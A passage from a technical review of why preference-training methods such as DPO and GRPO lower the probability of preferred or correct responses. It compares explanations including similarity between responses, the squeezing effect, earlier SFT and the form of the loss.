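which is the direction of Yuan and colleagues' normalized step. In this simplified case, ComPO reaches by trial and error the direction that they compute from gradients. It should therefore have the same strength, which is that the preferred response does not fall, and the same weakness, which is that nearly identical responses barely separate.

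Unlike this ideal, the practical version of ComPO changes only the output layer, which contains the token unembeddings. The hidden embeddings therefore stay fixed for the low-margin pairs. When they are fixed, even DPO cannot lower the preferred token's probability when it trains on a single pair of one-token answers. Some of ComPO's benefit may therefore come from leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Running DPO on only the output layer for the same pairs would show how much.

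The 2026 version also has the model generate unlabelled answers, which are used to measure how far the model has moved from the reference model and to limit the step size. The paper reports higher length-adjusted win rates than existing direct methods on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma-2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. ComPO selects pairs by likelihood rather than similarity, and it also changes the update rule and the set of trained parameters. These gains and the signs of reduced displacement mentioned earlier could therefore have several causes.

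### Right and wrong answers that share their steps

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a wrong answer often contains mostly correct work. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each question from the model and scores each one, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then raises the probability of every token in the answers that score above the group's average and lowers it for every token in the others.

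GRPO weights each answer by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When most answers are right, the few wrong ones receive the strongest push. For example, if six of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The weights sum to zero, so the upward and downward pushes on the answers' probabilities balance, as they do in DPO.

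Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how GRPO changes the probability of correct answers. They tested two small Qwen2.5 models and one small DeepSeek model on questions from MATH and AIME. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each remaining question, they made one GRPO update on that question alone, recorded the average change in the log-probability of its correct answers, and restored the original parameters before the next question.

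Many right answers gained very little probability, and with the DeepSeek model, a sizeable share lost some. Deng and colleagues say a right answer shows lazy likelihood displacement if its log-probability falls, or if it rises by less than a small threshold. The term is therefore broader than likelihood displacement in DPO, and evidence for it often shows only a small gain.

When the updates were repeated without the penalty on wrong answers, the right answers gained far more, several times as much for many of the questions that had gained least. Since each comparison starts from the same parameters and involves one question, the penalty must have limited the gains of the right answers. For a few questions with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gains were instead larger with the penalty. Over a full training run, removing the penalty reduced that model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks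 to 39.84%, compared with 41.14% for ordinary GRPO.

Among the questions with the smallest gains, Deng and colleagues found wrong answers that were nearly right or that gave the correct result in the wrong format. One example asks how many odd primes are below 30. The right answer lists the primes, lists the odd numbers, and counts nine numbers that are in both lists. The wrong answer follows the same steps but leaves out 29 at the end and gives 8. GRPO penalizes every token of the wrong answer equally, including the correct steps.

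They extend Razin and colleagues' theorem from a pair of answers to a group. The resulting score adds up the inner products between the hidden embeddings of right and wrong answers and subtracts the corresponding sum among the right ones. Unlike CHES, it keeps the coefficients, which depend on how uncertain the model is at each position. To test the score, they ranked questions by it and checked the overlap with the questions whose right answers gained the least probability.

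| Model | Questions | Overlap in the top 10 | Expected by chance | Overlap in the top 15 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 57 | 50% | 17.5% | 75% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47 | 60% | 21.3% | 75% | 31.9% |

The 75% cannot be exact, because 11 of 15 is 73% and 12 of 15 is 80%, but either overlap is well above chance. Length may contribute to the overlap, as with CHES, because both the score and the change in log-probability are sums over tokens.

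### Removing the penalty from selected tokens

Deng and colleagues then used the theory to choose which tokens to spare. For a token at position $j$ of a wrong answer, they compute

$$s_j=\sum_i\sum_k \alpha^-_{i,k,j}\;h^+_{i,k}\cdot h^-_j ,$$

where $h^-_j$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts that token, $h^+_{i,k}$ is the one for the $k$-th token of right answer $i$, and $\alpha^-_{i,k,j}$ is the coefficient for the two positions. A high value means that penalizing the token should pull the right answers down strongly. In the example about primes, the tokens with high scores include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all of which belong to correct steps.

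The method, called NTHR (negative token hidden reward), reduces the penalty on tokens whose score is above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest average influence that any one right answer has on the right answers as a group. In the single-update test, Deng and colleagues removed the penalty on the selected tokens completely. For comparison, they removed it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the wrong answers.

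Removing the penalty from the selected tokens increased the gain for right answers on every question. Removing it from randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly. This is the best-controlled intervention because both versions start from the same parameters, train on the same answers, and exempt the same number of tokens from the penalty. A weaker overall penalty therefore cannot explain the difference unless the selected tokens carried more of the penalty.

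The random control matches the number of tokens but not the size of their gradients, and the tokens selected by the NTHR score probably have larger gradients. A random selection will include many tokens that are nearly certain given the words before them, and training on such a token barely changes the model. The NTHR score is higher for less predictable tokens, because the coefficient is larger there, and for tokens whose hidden embeddings resemble those of the right answers. A stricter control would spare tokens with equally large gradients but without this resemblance.

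After full training runs on MATH, every model had a higher average score with NTHR than with GRPO. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46% | 11.72% | 12.66% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06% | 26.96% | 28.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10% | 41.14% | 41.94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36% | 33.88% | 36.30% |

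These gains come from only a few problems. The 3B model improved most on AMC, where its score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, a difference of five problems at 2.5 points each. Its scores on the other four benchmarks fell slightly in total. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one extra AIME problem accounts for most of the improvement. The benchmark comparison also leaves out the random-token version, so it does not test whether the choice of spared tokens matters. The single-update measurements are better evidence for spillover, and the benchmark scores suggest at most that reducing spillover does no harm.

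In GRPO, unlike in most of the DPO experiments, the model always trains on answers it has just generated. Ren and Sutherland had proposed making DPO's data more like this to counter the squeezing effect. But training on fresh samples does not remove the problem, because GRPO still holds down the probability of correct answers.

### Search agents whose training collapses

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) later studied what happens when such effects build up over a long training run. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, they trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions using a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the documents the search engine returns, and either searches again or answers. GRPO is popular for this kind of training but often collapses partway through, when the reward suddenly drops and the model starts to produce nonsense.

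Deng and colleagues describe three phases of training. At first the reward rises while the log-probability of correct responses stays flat. From about step 60 to step 120 in the run they plot, the log-probability declines slowly while the reward keeps rising. Then the log-probability drops sharply, the gradients become very large and training fails. They call this third phase a death spiral, in which low-probability responses produce larger gradients, which lower the probabilities further.

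They also repeated the single-update test at different points in training, with eight responses to each of the first 50 training questions. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the log-probability of the correct responses for more than half of the questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. The model's uncertainty about its next token rose sharply over the same period, but response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so longer responses were not the reason.

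A wrong response can resemble a correct one in its first search, because a good query can still lead to a wrong answer. Deng and colleagues counted a wrong response's first query as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a query from a correct response. The share of wrong responses that began with a correct query rose to about 60% by training step 140, so GRPO was increasingly penalizing searches that the model should have kept making. The log-probability of the first query also fell faster than that of the next step in the response, and dropped below it at around training step 110, when about half of the wrong responses began with a correct query.

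Overlap of this kind can explain why the first query stops gaining, but not why it falls. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and each correct response has a weight of +1 and each wrong one −1. If all four correct responses and two of the wrong ones begin with the same query, the weights on that query add up to +2, compared with +4 if no wrong response shared it. The query stops gaining only when all four wrong responses share it, which brings the total to zero.

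Similarity between correct and wrong responses is not enough to lower the probability of the correct ones. The paper's theory also requires the model to find the wrong responses unlikely. Two queries can retrieve the same documents but be worded differently, and an unlikely wording in a wrong response produces a larger gradient, which can outweigh the gradients from correct responses. Wrong responses are often unlikely when the model uses search, because the retrieved documents are unlike the model's own text and each additional round of searching lowers the probability of what it writes next. Updates on other questions may also contribute to the drop in probability.

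The overlap in queries and the fall in log-probability both grew over the same training run. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because many other quantities would have grown over the run too. Other researchers had attributed the collapse solely to wrong responses that the model was unlikely to generate, or to small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

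The study's remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when the log-probability of one of the model's actions falls, and applies it only to the tokens responsible. It prevented the collapse and raised the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks by 45.2% for the 3B model and 37.1% for the 7B model, relative to ordinary GRPO. Like DPOP, LLDS responds to a fall in probability whatever the cause, so it would help even if similarity had nothing to do with the collapse. Much of the gain probably comes from avoiding the collapse, because ordinary GRPO is so unstable in this setting.

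## Other explanations and how far they account for the fall

Researchers have also attributed the fall to the softmax function, earlier SFT, the form of the loss and a few unlikely tokens. The best way to compare these explanations is to look at pairs whose two responses have little in common. Spillover between similar responses should barely affect the preferred response's probability in such pairs, so a large fall there would need another cause.

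### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland argue that when training pushes down a response the model already finds unlikely, probability moves to whatever the model finds most likely. Everything else loses, often including the preferred response. Ren explains the mechanism with a model whose hidden embedding $h$ stays fixed while the token unembeddings change. One step against token $d$ changes the scores by

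$$\Delta z_i = s\,\pi_i \;\;\text{for } i\neq d, \qquad \Delta z_d = -s\,(1-\pi_d), \qquad s=\eta\lVert h\rVert^2 .$$

Each of the other tokens gains score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows the result for a vocabulary of four tokens with $s=1$.

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing D down and B up |
|---|---|---|---|
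| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| B (preferred) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| D (dispreferred) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

D's probability was only 0.01, so nearly all of A's 0.10 gain comes from B and C. To first order, a token other than $d$ gains probability only if its probability exceeds $\sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_d$. That threshold is 0.53 here, and only A is above it. If the step pushed down A instead, the threshold would be negative and B, C and D would all gain. The effect is therefore worst when the model is confident and the token being pushed down is already unlikely. DPO itself creates this situation, because it keeps lowering the probability of dispreferred responses.

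Razin and colleagues object that DPO also pushes the preferred response up. In the fixed-embedding model, the upward push on B lowers the scores of A and C by exactly as much as the downward push on D raises them. The net changes are +1 for B and −1 for D, and B's probability doubles, as the last column shows. This is the frozen-embedding result described earlier, that the preferred token in a single one-token pair can never lose probability. Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing cannot be the full explanation and that changes in the hidden embeddings also matter.

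Ren answers this objection in a 2025 thesis. Ren accepts that the two pushes cancel when both tokens follow the same text, but points out that longer responses soon diverge. In one example, one response begins "I think" and the other begins "I don't believe". Ren says that full cancellation happens only at the first token. It actually extends to the second, since "think" and "don't" both follow "I". From the third token on, the model is predicting from different text in each response, and the downward push has no matching upward push.

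The answer is sound but incomplete. The proof does cover only one-token responses, but an unmatched push at some point in the dispreferred response can lower the preferred response's probability only if it carries over to that response. How far it carries depends on how similar the two responses are by the kernel measure. Ren lists this similarity among the factors that determine how far squeezing spreads, so the repaired explanation still relies partly on similarity, which it was supposed to replace.

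Ren attributes the fall mainly to the other pairs in the dataset. The thesis describes three influences on a preferred response: a strong upward push from its own training, a weaker downward push from its dispreferred partner, and many small downward pushes from the dispreferred responses to other prompts. According to the thesis, the small pushes add up over a pass through the data and outweigh the strong upward push. Ren leaves out the upward pushes from other prompts' preferred responses, arguing that their effect is local. The claim that the partner's push is weaker than the response's own upward push also assumes that the dispreferred response's gradient isn't much longer than the preferred response's, but Yuan and colleagues found that it is often longer.

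Squeezing does not easily explain the one-word Persona runs, in which the preferred token lost probability partway through training. Each run used a single prompt, so no other pairs could contribute, and both tokens followed the same text. Neither form of squeezing can cause the fall under these conditions, at least when training steps are small, so changes in the hidden embeddings must be able to lower a preferred response's probability without squeezing.

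### Evidence for squeezing

The most distinctive evidence is that some sequences became more likely during DPO. Ren built one by taking, at each position in a preferred response, the model's most probable token given the preceding text. The resulting sequence need not make sense as a sentence. Its log-probability rose, as did that of a second sequence built the same way from a random piece of text, while those of the other tracked responses fell.

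Squeezing predicts this, while the similarity explanation gives no particular reason to expect it. Squeezing could also be tested more finely without extra training. If it causes the fall, the preferred response should lose probability mostly at positions where its token is not the model's first choice, and its token should gain probability where it is the first choice, like A in the example.

Ren also tested extended SFT, the remedy mentioned earlier, which raises the probability of the dispreferred response before DPO begins. Ren then used language models to judge the resulting answers against those from the usual procedure.

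| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. But in Mouiche and Bahi's comparison on Pythia-410M, extra SFT made the probability of unrelated responses fall less and did not help the preferred ones. Reducing the squeezing effect seems to have weakened only the general fall, at least in that small model.

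Whether squeezing competes with similarity depends on what "similarity" means. In the four-token example, the gradients of B and D have an inner product of

$$\lVert h\rVert^2\Big(\sum_j\pi_j^2-\pi_B-\pi_D\Big)\approx 0.33\,\lVert h\rVert^2 .$$

The gradient inner product is positive even though nothing in the example makes B and D alike. Their gradients overlap because both are unlikely and the model strongly favours A, so a push against either one raises A. To first order, then, the inner product already includes squeezing. Squeezing is one source of similarity if similarity means overlapping gradients, but a separate cause of the fall if it means shared wording, meaning or hidden embeddings. Yang and colleagues took the positive inner products in most UltraFeedback pairs as a sign of similarity, but some of those values may come from squeezing, which weakens this evidence from ordinary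 data.

For very dissimilar pairs, squeezing predicts a larger fall when the dispreferred response is one the model would never write than when it is plausible. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, makes this argument about "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that are easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. DPO's loss on such a pair is small, but the paper argues that DPO often does not weaken the gradient enough to match. It attributes the problem to this unregulated gradient, not to preference training in general.

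DPO's weighting allows this because, on the first step, it gives a very unlikely dispreferred response the same weight as any other. A developer worried about similarity would choose pairs of clearly different responses, while one worried about easy negatives would avoid dispreferred responses that are too obviously bad. These choices do not always conflict, because a plausible response can still differ greatly from the preferred one.

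### Separating the upward and downward pushes

To check that the pushes do not cancel out in longer responses, Ren trained a small model that predicts each token from the one before it. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, each with a fixed random vector as its hidden embedding. The preferred and dispreferred sequences were equally long and made of random tokens. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter. Adding equally strong downward pushes on the dispreferred sequences made the predictions more peaked.

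The experiment is useful because the sequences in a pair were random and not designed to resemble each other. But the flatter predictions have a simple explanation. Every token was equally common in the training data, so a model that learned the data well would make flat predictions. Peaked predictions do not necessarily mean that preferred sequences lost probability either. In the four-token example, repeating the combined step would drive the probability of B, the preferred token, towards 1 and make the prediction extremely peaked. Reporting the log-probability of the preferred sequences would show whether they lost probability.

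Deng and colleagues' GRPO experiments separated the effect of rewarding correct answers from that of penalising wrong ones in language models. Similarity and squeezing both predict that correct answers gain more without the penalty, so it is more informative to compare which tokens were spared from it. Sparing the selected tokens worked better than sparing random ones, which favours similarity. However, this comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the score used to select tokens also favours less predictable ones, which matter most for squeezing.

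### The earlier SFT stage

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* argues that the fall is a mathematical consequence of starting from a model trained on the preferred responses. Take responses sampled from the reference model and average the change in their log-probability since training began. For any later model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0 .$$

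The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so any change to the model makes the average change in log-probability negative. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The first log-probability rises by 0.47 and the second falls by 0.92, for an average change of −0.22.

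The formula concerns typical responses from the reference model, and the paper acknowledges that the formula alone does not require the probability of preferred responses to fall. But if developers create the reference model by running SFT on the preferred responses, those responses can be treated as samples from it, and their average log-probability must then fall during DPO.

That step is only approximate. A dataset usually contains one preferred response per prompt, and SFT does not make that response a typical sample from the model. When both responses come from the reference model, the formula applies to them together, before a judge picks the better one. If the divergence is 5, the average change must be −5, which is possible with a rise of 2 for preferred responses and a fall of 12 for dispreferred ones. The formula also describes fresh samples, while DPO directly pushes up the preferred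 responses in its training data.

The formula implies that a typical response must lose log-probability on average, but it also does not identify the mechanism or which updates cause the loss. It holds for every kind of training, and would hold even if updates on one response never affected similar responses.

The paper's comparison of DPO with and without SFT used Pythia 2.8B and the TL;DR summaries. Without SFT, preferred responses stayed above their starting probability. The paper also reports results for a related method, contrastive preference learning, on a robot bin-picking task, where the corresponding values rose without SFT.

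Results described earlier show that SFT is not necessary for the fall. Preferred responses lost probability without earlier SFT on them in some of the one-word runs, in GPT-2 Medium and in the TL;DR runs by Yuan and colleagues. Mouiche and Bahi also showed, with their gated loss, that a fall does not always follow SFT. Pang and colleagues found steeper falls after SFT, which suggests that SFT makes the problem worse, and it can do so alongside spillover.

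The argument does not depend on the dispreferred response, so it predicts the same average fall for similar and dissimilar pairs if training moves the model equally far from its starting point in both cases. The experiments in *From $r$ to $Q^*$* compare training with and without SFT but do not separate pairs by similarity. A direct test would be to train on similar and dissimilar pairs, each with and without earlier SFT.

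### The shape of the loss

The under-specification that Yuan and colleagues described explains why the log-probability of the preferred response can fall, but not why it does, since the same loss also allows the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses to rise.

Chen and colleagues offer a more specific version of this explanation, attributing the fall to the weights that the loss puts on the two responses. They compared DPO with DIL-BCE on Mistral-7B, and both losses widened the margin. DPO lowered both log-probabilities, while DIL-BCE lowered the dispreferred one without lowering the preferred one as much.

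The weights explain the difference. Let $\tilde z_w$ and $\tilde z_l$ be the changes in the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities relative to the reference model. DIL-BCE's weights are

$$d_w=\sigma(-\tilde z_w), \qquad d_l=\sigma(\tilde z_l).$$

Both weights are 0.5 at the start of training, so their ratio is 1, as in DPO. Once the preferred response has lost 2 and the dispreferred one 3, the weights are 0.88 and 0.05, and the upward push is about 19 times as strong as the downward one, whereas DPO's ratio would still be 1. This fits the paper's observation that the preferred response may stop being dragged down only after an early stage of training.

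Changing the loss can therefore change the outcome even when the two responses in each training pair stay equally similar. But the loss is not a competing explanation, because the weight $d_l$ only scales the spillover from the dispreferred response. For a dissimilar pair with an inner product near zero, Chen and colleagues' formula predicts no fall from the pair's own update, whatever the weights. Their comparison does not test this prediction because it varies only the loss, not the similarity.

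DPO gives equal weight to the log-probability gradients of the two responses, even though a stronger claim holds that it lowers the dispreferred response more forcefully than it raises the preferred one. That claim is true in terms of probabilities, because the slope of the loss is proportional to $1/\pi(y^+\mid x)$ for the preferred response and $1/\pi(y^-\mid x)$ for the dispreferred one. If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.01, the loss is 20 times as sensitive to a given change in the dispreferred probability. But training changes probabilities only through the parameters. The gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the factor of 20 cancels. Any remaining imbalance comes from the lengths of the log-probability gradients, which the similarity account already includes.

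*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall to a missing normalization term. In the derivation of DPO, each response's reward includes a term that makes all the probabilities sum to one. The term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other. The paper argues that, as a result, nothing in DPO preserves the total probability of the pair. In its example, a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and training teaches it to prefer B to A. If the probabilities of A and B both fall, the probability of C rises, even though C never appeared in the data.

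A language model with a softmax output always gives probabilities that sum to one, as the paper notes, so the model itself is always normalized. The problem is again under-specification, because the loss doesn't specify how much probability the pair of responses should keep.

The paper's remedy, N-DPO, penalizes changes in the total probability of the two responses, after adjusting for their lengths. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, N-DPO kept the likelihood of preferred responses roughly steady. The table shows its effect on answer quality, measured by length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and on the average score across seven general benchmarks.

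| Training | Win rate | Change in benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.84% | 0 |
| DPO | 21.72% | −3.25 points |
| N-DPO | 24.97% | +3.04 points |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.12% | +0.53 points |
| DPOP | 15.92% | +1.38 points |

These results support the method more than the proposed cause of the fall, because the penalty counteracts a fall from any cause. DPO also won more comparisons than the two methods that specifically support the preferred response's probability, so preventing the fall is not enough to produce better answers.

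Im and colleagues also argue that similarity cannot be the general explanation, because earlier analyses covered losses with a reference model or losses without one, but not both. This is not quite right, since Razin and colleagues extended their analysis to SimPO and CPO, which have no reference model. A reference model affects the strength of each step but not the inner product between the two responses.

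### A few tokens with very large falls

To find where in a response the fall occurs, Im and colleagues also measured how much each token's log-probability changed between the reference model and the trained one. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most changes were between −2.5 and +2.5. But the largest fall in each response was most often around −10, which divides a token's probability by about 22,000.

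The lowest of several hundred numbers is always fairly extreme, so we should expect some gap. But if the changes followed a bell curve with 95% of them within 2.5 of zero, the lowest of 300 would typically be about −3.6, and −10 is far below that. N-DPO greatly reduced these largest falls while leaving the overall distribution almost unchanged. Im and colleagues conclude from the shapes of the distributions that a small set of tokens accounts for most of the displacement, though they don't give a figure for the share.

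This helps explain how a model can improve while its preferred responses become less likely. If one word becomes 22,000 times less likely, the model will almost never reproduce the response exactly, but it may give the same answer using a synonym. The harm would be greater if the word were the result of a calculation.

Im and colleagues suggest that unlikely tokens dominate the gradient. Their formula divides the gradient of each token's probability by that probability, which would give very unlikely tokens an enormous influence if the numerator stayed the same size. With a softmax, the numerator shrinks along with the probability, so the residual for a single token is never longer than $\sqrt2$. Unlikely tokens do have much longer residuals than nearly certain ones, but the residual is about as long at a probability of 0.01 as at one in ten million. Low probability alone therefore cannot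 explain why one unlikely token falls by 10 and another barely moves.

The finding describes where the fall happens, so it is compatible with several causes. Squeezing would cause large falls at tokens that were not the model's first choice, while similarity would cause them at tokens that the network processes much like positions in the dispreferred response. Researchers could compare the two explanations by checking which property better predicts the unusually large falls within the same responses. Concentrated falls would also be a problem for the CHES score, because it gives every position equal weight.

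If low probability rather than similarity explains the outliers, they should be as large in dissimilar pairs as in similar ones, but Im and colleagues' main analysis does not divide pairs by similarity.

### Results for dissimilar pairs

In the closest existing test, Razin and colleagues ranked training pairs by CHES score and found that preferred responses gained probability when they trained on the lowest-scoring pairs. This is evidence against any explanation in which DPO always lowers the probability of preferred responses, but it does not rule out squeezing. High-scoring pairs usually have longer dispreferred responses, so they also involve more downward pushes that could squeeze probability away from other responses. Either similarity or squeezing could therefore produce the predicted order.

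The results on human-labelled refusal data also favour similarity over squeezing as an explanation. The two responses in each pair differed clearly in meaning, and the preferred ones gained probability, whereas squeezing predicts a fall. But the source of the responses and the learning rate also differed from the other runs, and the argument about SFT did not apply to responses written by other models.

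When Kim and colleagues took training steps on single pairs, the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed, so squeezing is weak at the start of training for pairs like theirs. It could still grow later, once the dispreferred responses have become very unlikely.

A cleaner experiment would replace only the dispreferred responses, using one set that closely resembles the preferred responses and another that does not. Both sets would be matched for length and for initial probability under the model. Matching the probabilities takes care, because an answer to a different question is usually far less likely than a real attempt at the right one. If similarity causes the fall, it should be much smaller with the dissimilar set, whereas if squeezing causes it, it should be about the same with both. No published study appears to have made this comparison.
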